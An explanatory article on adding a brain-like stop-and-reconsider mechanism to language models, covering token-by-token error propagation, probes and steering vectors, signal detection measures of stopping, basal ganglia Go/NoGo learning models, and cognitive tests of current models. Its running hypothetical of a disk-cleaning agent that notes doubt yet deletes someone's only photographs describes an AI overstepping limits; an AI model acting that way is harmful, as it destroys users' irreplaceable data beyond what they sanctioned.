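# Giving language models a brain-like ability to stop and reconsider

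## What would it mean for a language model to stop and reconsider?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do systems that write software or search through scientific papers with little supervision. When these systems make a mistake early in a long piece of work, it can spoil much of what follows. The human brain learns to hold back actions, and perhaps thoughts, that it predicts will turn out badly, which leaves room for something else. Some researchers think language models could have a similar *stop-and-reconsider mechanism*, which would detect a likely mistake, interrupt what is under way and let the model consider an alternative.

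Discussions of this idea tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence: that models lack a mechanism for stopping to reconsider and need one, that adding some form of it improves their work, and that copying the brain's version improves their work more than a simpler design would. For example, a model could benefit a good deal from a simple checking routine but gain nothing from parts modelled on brain anatomy.

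### Writing without a delete key

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps. For a passage of three tokens, a, b and c, it is

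$$P(abc) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid ab)$$

where the last factor, for example, is the probability of c given that a and b came before it.

*Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this left-to-right design as dominant and notes that committing to choices one at a time makes earlier ones hard to revisit.

Suppose a model has written "17 × 24 =". It may give most of the probability to 408, which is right, and a little to 398. Now and then the software picks 398, and the model then bases its later predictions on text that includes the wrong number. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this the main structural weakness of the design, since the model cannot roll the error back and the error may spread through the rest of the reasoning. The error doesn't always spread, because the model can still write "wait, that's wrong" and work the product out again. Researchers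 call this *backtracking*. The model abandons one line of reasoning for another while the earlier text stays in place.

A language model can be given the ability to delete what it has written. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trained small experimental models whose vocabulary includes actions for inserting a token, moving a cursor and deleting. For about one token in twenty, the training examples showed a wrong token, an immediate deletion and then the right token. Diab left the wrong token out of the training signal so that the models would learn to delete mistakes without learning to make them. The trained models deleted accidental repetitions 85–87% of the time and correct tokens 1–4% of the time, but they rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible in context.

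Letting a language model change what it has written is only part of the difficulty, and perhaps the easier part. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes, show the same gap between being able to revise and revising well. The model described in *Sumi* (2026) can overwrite any token it has already produced. When it was given up to seven extra passes to improve finished answers, at least 58% of the revision steps overwrote something, but mostly the model swapped a token for another and then swapped it back. At most 1% of the final tokens changed, and accuracy stayed the same. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes a similar failure in a related family of models to their training, which grades them only on tokens that have been blanked out. They are not directly trained to tell which of the visible tokens are wrong.

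A lesson of that kind might draw on the model's internal computation. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, from which it derives the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict a property such as correctness from the hidden states. They can also change the hidden states while the model is writing by adding a *steering vector*, a direction chosen to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) builds a steering vector for a concept by recording the hidden state at a noun, subtracting the average over many nouns and, for most models, scaling the difference to length one. Adding a multiple of this vector during generation pushes the model toward that concept.

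Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, text that works through a problem before the final answer. Developers shape these traces with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A *tool-using agent* is a model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as running code or sending an email, and returns the results. Unlike a sentence in a draft, a command that has already run can't be undone by deleting it from the record, so an agent has to stop before the command goes out.

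### Five parts of the mechanism

Suppose an agent told to free up disk space is about to delete a folder holding the only copy of someone's photographs. To stop and reconsider, it first needs a *warning signal*, a quantity that tends to be higher when things are going wrong. This could come from a probe, a second model that reads the plan, or the agent's own confidence rating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, such ratings are somewhat informative in both humans and language models because high confidence usually goes with a correct answer, though both are overconfident.

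That overconfidence matters for the *threshold*, the level at which the signal triggers a stop. If the ratings all run high, a rule that stops the agent whenever its stated confidence drops below 50% will stop it too rarely, even if the ratings reliably rank good commands above bad ones.

The signal must also be able to *interrupt* the action. A model can write "I'm not sure this folder has a backup" in its reasoning and then delete the folder anyway. Stopping the deletion still leaves the disk full, so the agent also needs an *alternative*, such as clearing temporary files or asking the owner, and a way to judge whether that alternative is better than the original plan.

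The remaining part is *learning from consequences* which commands to stop at. A programmer can write a rule such as "ask before deleting photographs", but it covers only what the programmer foresaw. A system that learns from outcomes could also learn to stop at commands nobody listed.

Some familiar behaviours resemble this mechanism but lack some of its parts. When a model refuses a dangerous request at the outset, there is nothing under way to interrupt. A model that begins to comply and then breaks off does count. An outside filter that blocks forbidden text interrupts the model but offers no alternative. If the filter's result goes back to the model and prompts a new attempt, the two together form a stop-and-reconsider mechanism.

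Stopping to reconsider is most easily confused with stopping because the work is done, since both can rely on the same signal. Suppose a probe estimates the chance that the answer so far is correct. A *controller*, a separate component that decides whether the model continues, can cut the reasoning short when the estimate is high, to save computing time, or make the model try another approach when it is low. Experiments on cutting reasoning short show that the estimate is informative, but not whether a model that stops at a low estimate then does any better.

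### Herd's proposal

Seth Herd worked for about 23 years on neural network models of brain function before moving to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argued for a brain-like remedy in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, posted on 12 February 2026. "Slop" here means output that is compelling but wrong, and metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.

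Herd claims that the brain's known mechanisms for metacognition seem to come from the same reinforcement learning that teaches movement. Through this process, which centres on a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia, the brain learns to stop physical or mental actions that predict a bad result. The person can then try another strategy or double-check a step. With practice these habits become automatic, so people barely notice them and seldom write them down. Herd suggests that models which learn mainly from written text may therefore pick up fewer of them.

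Herd names three ways to give models a similar ability. The first is to copy the brain's mechanism by building a component that learns from disappointing results which moves to suppress. The second leaves the model's design alone and trains it to behave similarly, stopping to check at the right moments. The third is *scaffolding*, where the program around the model imposes the pause. *System 2 Alignment*, an earlier post by Herd, describes a review that runs before any tool call, can use a fresh copy of the model as an independent judge, and takes more effort when the decision matters more. Developers could script such a review or train the model to do it.

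Each route handles a different part of the mechanism well. A scripted review interrupts every time, because the program will not run the command until the review is over, but consequences don't change the review unless someone rewrites the script. Training lets the model learn from consequences, but the interruption then depends on the model producing the right words at the right time. Copying the brain's circuit could combine a learned signal and an interruption in a single component, but that component would still need a source of alternatives. Herd writes that some existing work already emulates the brain's mechanisms. The closest example among the studies he then summarises is Meta-R1, a 2025 system in which a separate process monitors a reasoning model and makes it stop, but he classifies it as scaffolding.

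Herd believes that models fall short of people here, and he thinks these routes are likely to work "at least to some degree". He does not think the neural details are "terribly relevant", although they might inspire designs. The brain's conflict detection seems to him to work much like a classifier trained on complex internal representations, which is close to the definition of a probe. If he is right, a probe may be enough, and there is little reason to think that a close copy of the brain would help more.

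He also says he is not advocating the work, which others are already doing and which could make AI systems more capable in dangerous ways. He wants people who plan for AI safety to consider that its benefits might outweigh that danger.

One commenter on the post suggested that a model has to write a word such as "wait" to record a decision and use it later. Herd agreed, and compared "wait" to the stop signal of the basal ganglia. But he added that models too readily accept the result of their second line of thought even when it is worse than the first, which is a failure in choosing between alternatives. Another commenter pointed out that a language model, unlike a person, does not change while it works on a task, which limits how it can learn from consequences. A brain can learn from a morning's mistake by the afternoon, but a model with fixed parameters has only what it learned in training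 and any notes in its context.

Herd's forecast is an informed judgement, and "to some degree" sets a low standard. A model that generated "wait" after every sentence would meet that standard by catching some errors. A proper test of the idea needs a measure that such a model would fail.

### Stopping often and stopping well

Psychologists have had one since the 1960s, under the name of signal detection theory. Count a stop as a *hit* when there was a real error and as a *false alarm* when nothing was wrong. Write H for the share of errors that trigger a stop, and FA for the share of correct steps that do. Then

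$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The picture behind the formulas has two bell curves of equal width, one for the strength of the warning signal on correct steps and one for its strength on errors. *Sensitivity*, d', is the distance between their peaks. The *criterion*, c, is where the system draws its stopping line relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that it stops readily.

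Imagine two systems that each work through 1,000 steps, 100 of them wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Errors caught, of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Needless stops, of 900 correct steps | 180 | 450 |
| Share of stops with a real error behind them | 31% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.82 |

System B's sensitivity, its ability to tell errors from correct steps, is slightly lower than System A's. It catches more errors because it stops about twice as often, 545 times compared with 260, so counting only the errors caught makes it look better.

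That does not make System B the wrong choice. It catches 15 more errors at the price of 270 more needless stops, or 18 for each extra error, so it is worth having if missing an error costs more than 18 times as much as stopping for nothing. An agent with access to someone's only photographs may well be in that position, and a model drafting a birthday message surely isn't. If designers can put the line wherever they like, the theory tells them to stop when the ratio of the signal's likelihood under an error to its likelihood under a correct step exceeds

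$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where V stands for the value of each good outcome and C for the cost of each mistake. With one error in ten steps, and counting only the costs, System A's line is ideal when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. System B's is ideal at about 35 times.

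*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, and warns that a test which scores only hits rewards checkers for being suspicious. It proposes planting true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of them the checker wrongly changes. Because these tests often contain few errors, a checker may catch all of them, and a hit rate of 1 makes d' infinite. The paper gives the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. False alarms are corrected in the same way.

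A value of d' also applies only to a particular kind of error. The deletion rates that Diab reports for accidental repetitions give a d' of roughly 3, which is excellent. The same models' d' for plausible wrong words must be far lower.

There is good evidence that the two quantities can vary independently in language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act when they should, so a hit in their work is a warranted action, whereas here it is a warranted stop. On a test of when to call a tool, two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, often for no reason. The models needed opposite corrections, which their accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

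The team then trained a probe on each model's own yes-or-no answers and used the resulting direction as a steering vector. In one model, this raised the tool-calling rate from 37% to 55%, while accuracy fell by about three points. When they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the criterion moved toward acting in all four and sensitivity did not change significantly, though the data could not rule out a modest change in two of them. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that inspects photographs of damaged buildings, concludes that ordinary classification scores cannot distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has become more inclined to flag everything as dangerous.

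A method that makes a language model stop more often may not increase its sensitivity, which is harder to improve. When Dong and colleagues trained four models on the correct answers, sensitivity rose in all of them and accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over to other tests.

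## How does the brain learn to stop an action or a thought?

The basal ganglia, which are central to Herd's proposal, lie between the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the lower centres that drive the muscles. At rest they hold movement back. Their output neurons fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, which sends signals back up to the frontal cortex. Neuroscientists call this *tonic inhibition*. A movement that the cortex is preparing can go ahead once this inhibition lifts.

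Two pathways control the brake. Both start in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, and work by inhibition. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains the effect of each pathway by counting its inhibitory links.

| Pathway | Each structure inhibits the next | Links | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (Go) | striatum, output nuclei, thalamus | 2 | easier |
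| Indirect (NoGo) | striatum, external globus pallidus, output nuclei, thalamus | 3 | harder |

In the direct pathway, the striatum inhibits the output nuclei of the basal ganglia. These nuclei normally inhibit the thalamus, so the thalamus becomes more active. The indirect pathway has the opposite effect because it includes an extra link. The striatum inhibits the external globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the output nuclei, so they inhibit the thalamus more strongly.

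The evidence for these opposite effects is good. When researchers use light to switch on one kind of striatal neuron in genetically modified mice, activating the direct pathway makes movement easier, and activating the indirect pathway suppresses it. But recordings from freely moving animals show that both pathways are active when a movement begins. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience therefore describes them as graded votes for and against an action, which can go ahead despite strong NoGo activity if the Go activity is stronger. The review *Erasing “bad memories”* (2025) also accepts that NoGo neurons take part in starting movements, but finds that direct manipulation clearly shows them inhibiting movement.

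### Learning from disappointment

Dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release into the striatum, trains both pathways. Its level rises briefly when an outcome is better than expected and dips when it is worse, so it signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Go and NoGo neurons carry different dopamine receptors (D1 and D2, respectively), which respond in opposite ways. A burst of dopamine strengthens active connections from the cortex onto Go neurons and weakens those onto NoGo neurons, and a dip does the reverse. After an action turns out worse than expected, the same situation should produce slightly less Go activity and slightly more NoGo activity for that action.

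Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, turned this idea into a compact mathematical model. It has a *critic*, which learns what reward to expect from each action, and two *actors*, which learn how strongly to promote and to suppress it. Jaskir, Frank and Liljeholm (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, give the original equations for an action a that brings a reward R at time t:

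$$\delta_t = R_t - V_t(a)$$

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha_c\,\delta_t$$

$$G_{t+1}(a) = G_t(a) + \alpha_G\,G_t(a)\,\delta_t$$

$$N_{t+1}(a) = N_t(a) - \alpha_N\,N_t(a)\,\delta_t$$

Here δ is the prediction error, V is the critic's expected value, G is the Go weight, N is the NoGo weight, and each α is a learning rate. The net tendency to take the action is

$$Act(a) = \beta_G\,G(a) - \beta_N\,N(a)$$

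where the two β terms set how much each weight counts. Suppose both are 1, both weights start at 1, the expected value starts at 0 and every learning rate is 0.1. The action then brings a reward of −1, perhaps a mild shock, twice in a row.

| | Prediction error | Expected value | Go weight | NoGo weight | Net tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first shock | −1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
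| After the second shock | −0.90 | −0.19 | 0.82 | 1.20 | −0.38 |

The second shock produces a slightly smaller prediction error than the first because the critic has already lowered its expected value. OpAL chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its net tendency. After the two shocks, the chance of repeating the action falls from 50% to about 41% if the alternative is untried and its tendency is still 0. If the agent kept taking the action, the expected value would approach −1 and the prediction error would approach 0. The Go weight would settle near 0.36 and the NoGo weight near 2.65, and the chance of choosing the action would be about 9%.

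The model also learns to withhold an action that brings less reward than predicted, even if the outcome isn't bad in itself. If the critic has learned to predict a reward of 1 and the action brings 0, the prediction error is −1, the same as for the first shock.

Keeping two weights, rather than one that can go up and down, is useful because the last two learning equations multiply by G and N, which makes a weight change faster as it grows. Over many trials, the Go weights become better at separating options that are often rewarded, and the NoGo weights become better at separating options that are rarely rewarded. Jaskir and colleagues built an extended model, OpAL*, to use this difference. It estimates how often rewards come in its surroundings and gives the NoGo weights more influence when rewards are rare.

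In simulations, OpAL* outperformed standard reinforcement learning models across a wide range of settings, most clearly when rewards were rare and there were many possible actions. This directly supports the idea that the brain's design can beat a simpler one, though only for repeated choices among options with hidden chances of reward. The advantage depended on combining the two pathways, the multiplication and the shifting dopamine level. When the Go and NoGo weights always count equally, the model behaves much like a standard learner with one actor, so copying the NoGo pathway alone might not help.

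The original equations also have a flaw, which *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* (2019) points out. If an action repeatedly brings a negative outcome and then a positive one, both weights shrink toward zero. For example, if prediction errors alternate between +1 and −1 and the learning rates are 0.1, each pair of errors multiplies the Go weight by 1.1 and then by 0.9, leaving 99% of it. The NoGo weight shrinks by the same proportion. After 500 pairs, less than 1% of each weight remains. OpAL* avoids this by learning more slowly as it becomes more certain and by rescaling the prediction error.

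It is less clear that real NoGo neurons learn the way the model requires. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) simulated both pathways with standard rules for how their connections change. The simulation learned to choose between two actions when correct choices were rewarded, but not when the only feedback was punishment for wrong ones. Under these rules, the dip in dopamine after a punishment strengthens whichever NoGo neurons were active at the time. If the wrong action went ahead because its NoGo neurons were quiet, the punishment may strengthen the ones that hold back the right action. OpAL avoids this problem by assumption, since its equations change only the weights of the action just taken.

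Animal experiments give some support to this account of learning. The review *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* (2025) reports that in mice, stimulating Go neurons is rewarding and stimulating NoGo neurons is unpleasant, but that learning can change or even reverse these roles.

The evidence from humans is more limited. In *Neural inhibition as implemented by an actor-critic model*, Araújo, Duarte and colleagues (2024) scanned adults who were learning to balance responding quickly against stopping when told. A dopamine-producing part of the midbrain was more active when people failed to stop than when they succeeded. People with more activity in the striatum on failed stops also tended to respond more slowly, which makes stopping easier. These are correlations, and the midbrain signal rose after errors, whereas in OpAL dopamine dips. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, so it can't show whether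 dopamine itself rose or fell.

### Stopping an action already under way

Learned NoGo weights can keep an action from starting, but stopping an action that has already begun requires a faster mechanism. Psychologists study this kind of stopping with the *stop-signal task*. On every trial, the participant sees a cue to respond, for example by pressing the left key. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows a fraction of a second later, and the participant tries to hold the response back. In the simpler go/no-go task, the first cue indicates whether to respond. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026) describes this as restraint rather than cancellation. The difference is similar to that between a language model refusing a request at the outset and breaking off partway through a response.

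Nobody can see a successful stop happen, because its result is that nothing happens. The *race model* infers its speed. It assumes that the cue starts a Go process and the signal starts a Stop process, and that whichever finishes first determines the outcome. If the Stop process always takes the same time, the *stop-signal reaction time* (SSRT), then

$$P(\text{respond} \mid \text{delay}) = P(T_{\text{Go}} < \text{delay} + \text{SSRT})$$

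where the delay is the time between cue and stop signal, and T is the time a response takes on trials without one. Suppose the signal comes 200 milliseconds after the cue and the participant still presses the key half the time. If half of that person's ordinary responses come within 430 milliseconds, the Stop process must finish at about that point, so it takes about 230 milliseconds.

The model correctly predicts that responses on failed stops are faster than average, since only a quick Go process can win the race. But Weber and colleagues warn that the two processes sometimes interfere with each other, especially when the signal comes soon after the cue. People also sometimes miss the signal, which makes their stopping look slower than it is. According to a more detailed statistical model, children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder stopped poorly because of lapses of attention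 rather than a slow Stop process.

The stop-signal task tests little besides the ability to interrupt an action. The experimenter provides the signal to stop, so a fast stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is no evidence that the person would notice a mistake without help.

In the standard account, the fast stop signal travels from the frontal cortex directly to the *subthalamic nucleus*, another part of the basal ganglia, along a *hyperdirect pathway* that skips the striatum. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei, which then inhibit the thalamus more strongly. This effect is broad enough that it can suppress many movements at once. *Cortico-subcortical β burst dynamics underlying movement cancellation in humans* (2021) used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of awake people. Successful stops came with more bursts of beta activity (rhythms of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second)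 in the subthalamic nucleus and thalamus than failed stops, and early bursts made success more likely.

### One process or two?

Recordings from rats suggested that this account was too simple. Schmidt and Berke (2017), in *A Pause-then-Cancel model of Stopping*, describe experiments in which a tone cued a rat to move its head left or right, and on 30% of trials a burst of noise cued it to stay put. Neurons in the subthalamic nucleus responded about 15 milliseconds after the noise, whether or not the rat stopped. They also responded to the tone, and many fired only once. Responses in an output nucleus peaked about 35 milliseconds after the noise and were strong only when the rat stopped.

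Fifteen milliseconds is too soon for much processing in the frontal cortex, since neurons in the part of the cortex that first receives sound typically need about 12 milliseconds just to respond to noise. Schmidt and Berke suggest a brainstem area as the source, because some of its neurons respond within about 9 milliseconds. If they're right, the earliest part of the stop, at least in rats, doesn't come from the frontal cortex.

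A response this brief and indiscriminate could delay a movement but probably not cancel it. The *arkypallidal* cells, a group of neurons in the globus pallidus that scientists had only recently characterised, probably did the cancelling. They send inhibition back to the striatum. Neurons in the globus pallidus responded to the stop noise after about 60–80 milliseconds but not to the tone. The arkypallidal cells responded fastest and most strongly, just before the striatum's preparation for the movement collapsed.

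Schmidt and Berke concluded that stopping has two stages. Any striking event triggers a fast *pause*, which gives a slower, more selective process time to check more accurately whether to cancel the action. In signal detection theory terms, the pause has a low threshold and many false alarms, which are tolerable because each delays the action by only tens of milliseconds.

Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026), in *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*, looked for the same pattern in 15 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus as treatment. The participants prepared to press a button with each hand. Then a change of colour told them to stop both hands, stop one, or ignore the change and carry on. All three signals first produced the same rise in beta bursts. When a hand had to continue, the bursts died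 down, and when both had to stop, they stayed above their normal rate for more than a second. The needless pause slowed the patients' responses, which took 809 milliseconds when they had to ignore a signal, compared with 673 when there was none.

Other evidence favours a single process. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025) measured electrical activity in the muscles. On many successful stops, the muscle had already begun to contract. In 17 people pressing keys, the contraction ended on average 201 milliseconds after the stop signal, compared with an SSRT of 217. In 20 people reaching with the whole arm, it ended at 168 milliseconds on trials where they stopped before moving, compared with an SSRT of 264. Magnetic stimulation of the brain showed that even an uninvolved hand was less excitable during this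 period. If broad suppression has already ended the muscle command, little time remains for a separate cancellation. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that the subthalamic nucleus in humans and monkeys lacks the very early response seen in rats and peaks at about 130–170 milliseconds.

Soh and colleagues found muscle activity that outlasted the SSRT, which would leave room for a second stage. But they averaged it over trials lined up on the signal, and Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues show that such an average can seem to fade slowly even if the muscle switches off abruptly, at a slightly different moment on each trial. The long-lasting beta bursts are harder to explain this way, but a similar rise in bursts followed the button press on trials where people responded, so the bursts may partly reflect the end of a movement rather than its cancellation.

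Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* that researchers have found few, if any, signs of a separate cancelling process in the motor system. The early, broad suppression is well supported in humans, but the second stage, cancelling, is still disputed.

A system that reconsiders has to change course as well as stop. *Common and unique neurophysiological signatures for the stopping and revising of actions* (2024) found that stopping an action and switching to another began with the same broad suppression. A later brain response grew with the amount of change required, so the paper proposes a pause followed by "retuning".

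Computer models can show which of these circuits would be strong enough to stop a movement. In *Arkypallidal neurons in the external globus pallidus can mediate inhibitory control*, Giossi, Bahuguna and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole network with spiking neurons and sent the stop signal to different groups of cells.

| Cells receiving the stop signal | Simulated trials stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
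| Subthalamic nucleus | 11% |
| Arkypallidal cells | 41% |
| NoGo neurons in the striatum | 71% |
| All three groups | 77% |

In the simulation, the subthalamic nucleus, which is central to the standard account, rarely stopped anything on its own, and silencing the arkypallidal cells reduced its success rate to about 1%. The signal worked best when delivered to the NoGo pathway, which learns from disappointing outcomes. If real brains work this way, learned suppression and the emergency stop have more in common than the standard account implies. But the team chose the signal's strength and timing based on how often the network stopped, so the percentages show what such a circuit could do and do not estimate how much each pathway contributes in a living brain.

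### Conflict and errors

Outside the laboratory there is often no stop signal, and the brain has to supply its own warning. According to *conflict-monitoring theory*, one source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It responds when incompatible actions are active at the same time, as a sign that more control is needed. One measure of conflict is the entropy of the choice,

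$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p is each action's share of the total support. With two actions at 95% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. With two evenly matched actions it reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

*A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) simulated how conflict between actions could lead to a better choice. In one task, a light appears on one side and the person has to look the other way. Habit activates an eye movement toward the light, while the prefrontal cortex, which holds the instruction, activates the opposite movement. Together, these competing signals raise activity in the anterior cingulate, which excites the subthalamic nucleus, making every movement harder to start. During this delay, the prefrontal cortex activates the NoGo neurons for the habitual movement and then the Go neurons for the correct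 one.

This is a small stop-and-reconsider mechanism in which the instruction already specifies the right alternative response. Wiecki and Frank reproduced the general pattern of many behavioural and brain recordings with one set of parameters, and did not try to match them exactly. Direct evidence for the link from the anterior cingulate to the subthalamic nucleus is weaker. Soh and colleagues found that beta activity over the middle of the frontal scalp rose and fell with activity in the subthalamic nucleus. However, they suspected that the scalp activity came from the presupplementary motor area, which neighbours the anterior cingulate, and scalp electrodes can't locate the source precisely.

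The anterior cingulate also seems to respond to mistakes. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response, often before any feedback arrives. Conflict-monitoring theory can explain this without a dedicated error detector. People often respond before they finish processing what they saw. As processing continues, support for the correct response builds up and conflicts with the response they just made. A competing theory attributes the voltage to a dopamine prediction error, triggered when the outcome is worse than expected.

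Conflict is an imperfect warning of error. It is high when someone chooses between two equally good routes home, even though neither choice would be a mistake. There is almost no conflict when someone confidently takes the wrong road, at least until an expected landmark fails to appear.

### From movements to thoughts

The first reason to extend this account to thinking is that every area of the frontal cortex, including those for planning and memory, has a loop through the basal ganglia similar to the one for movement. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, O'Reilly, Nair, Herd and colleagues (2020) argue that these loops select thoughts in much the same way as movements.

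Their *Proposer-Predictor-Actor-Critic model* considers plans one at a time. The Proposer, in the cortex, suggests a plan that fits the situation and the goal. The Predictor, also in the cortex, estimates where it would lead. The basal ganglia are the Actor, and they accept or reject the plan based on that prediction. If they reject it, the Proposer suggests another. The dopamine system is the Critic, which compares results with expectations and trains the Actor. For example, someone booking a trip might think of a direct afternoon flight, predict that it will cost too much, reject it, and only then think of flying in the morning.

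Considering one plan at a time is slow, but it lets the whole cortex work on each prediction. It also simplifies the Actor's job, which is to accept plans that seem likely to bring a reward and reject the rest. On this account, careful deliberation is a long series of quick yes-or-no decisions. When time is short or little is at stake, the Actor can accept the first plan without predicting its outcome, and the result looks like a habit.

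The model has all five parts of a stop-and-reconsider mechanism. A prediction provides the warning, the Actor's training sets the threshold, a rejection interrupts the plan, the Proposer supplies an alternative, and dopamine drives learning from the consequences. The model is still largely a theory. O'Reilly and colleagues ran it on an abstract task in which each plan always led to the same outcome, which showed that such a system can work but not that people think this way.

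Most experiments on thought have tested only whether the machinery that stops movements can also disrupt thinking. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, asked 20 volunteers to hold a string of consonants in mind. Just before the memory test, they heard a sound, usually a familiar tone but birdsong on one trial in five. Accuracy was 77.9% after the tone and 71.4% after birdsong, and a second group of 20 showed a similar drop.

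The second group also did a stop-signal task while Wessel and colleagues recorded their brain activity. The component of the recording that marked successful stopping also responded to the birdsong. On trials where memory then failed, more surprising sounds tended to come with a stronger slow rhythm in this component. A statistical analysis suggested that surprise affected memory partly through this activity, though only 14 of the 20 participants had enough trials to include. In seven people with Parkinson's disease, surprising sounds also increased activity in the subthalamic nucleus.

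These links are correlational, so Heston, Friedman and colleagues (2020) intervened in mice in *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*. A mouse poked its nose into a lit hole, waited, and then had to choose the same hole from three. An unexpected noise and light during the wait slowed correct responses and made the mice fail to respond more often. Switching on the subthalamic nucleus for a quarter of a second had the same effects. Switching it off during the surprise removed most of the slowing but did not reduce the errors.

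That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that the subthalamic nucleus interrupts thought. If surprise disrupted memory through this nucleus, silencing it should have protected the mice from mistakes. Activating it also didn't make them choose the wrong hole significantly more often. It mainly made them fail to respond, which could mean that they forgot the location or simply that they did not move. The experiment gives firm support for the nucleus's role in slowing behaviour, but much weaker support for a role in stopping thoughts.

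Surprise is also a poor model of reconsidering, because it disrupts a useful memory instead of a bad idea. Studies in which people deliberately suppress an unwanted memory are closer. *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* (2018) pools brain-imaging studies of suppressing memories and of stopping movements, and argues that the basal ganglia contribute to both. It advises caution about the subthalamic nucleus, which is so small that the signal attributed to it may come from neighbouring regions. In these studies, too, the experimenter tells people what to suppress. Testing whether the brain learns to stop unpromising thoughts as it learns to stop unrewarding movements would require a different experiment, such as one that lets a line of reasoning repeatedly lead to disappointment and measures whether NoGo activity against it grows.

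## Do present models stop when they should?

Psychologists study stopping with simple laboratory tasks, and several research groups have given such tasks to language models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 13 psychological tasks into text, ran them on 54 models with downloadable weights and compared the results with published data from people.

One of the 13 is the Stroop task, in which a colour word such as RED appears in blue ink and the participant has to follow the rule of naming the ink colour, despite the easier habit of reading the word. When the word and ink colour differed, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models gave the word instead of the ink colour on 37.6% of these trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

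The weakness is much smaller in large models. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), conflict lowered accuracy by only about 4 points more than it did in people, and the margin of error includes zero. The same nine models made no errors on the go/no-go task, in which a model should answer PRESS to one colour and WITHHOLD otherwise, whereas people wrongly pressed on 21% of no-go trials. Psychologists call a wrong press a "false alarm", although it is a failure to stop rather than a needless stop.

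That perfect score is weak evidence of an ability to stop. People press wrongly partly because they have to respond fast, with a finger ready to move. The text version has no deadline and requires no movement. The model reads the whole trial before it produces its first token, so it has no response under way to cancel, and the task mostly measures whether it can follow a rule. The text version of the Stroop task loses something too, because it replaces the ink with a written label and records no reaction times, even though conflict also slows people down. Hou and colleagues did not include a stop-signal task or test people on the text versions.

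Another task in the set comes closer to reconsidering, because it measures whether confidence affects what a model does. The models judged whether strings of letters fitted a grammar and bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the 54 models bet the same amount every time. Google's Gemma 3 27B judged 86.7% of the strings correctly and always placed the low bet. But much of the repeated betting was a preference for a label. When Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets with letters and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. On general-knowledge questions, the probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence ratings did. The confidence the models stated in words was much less informative.

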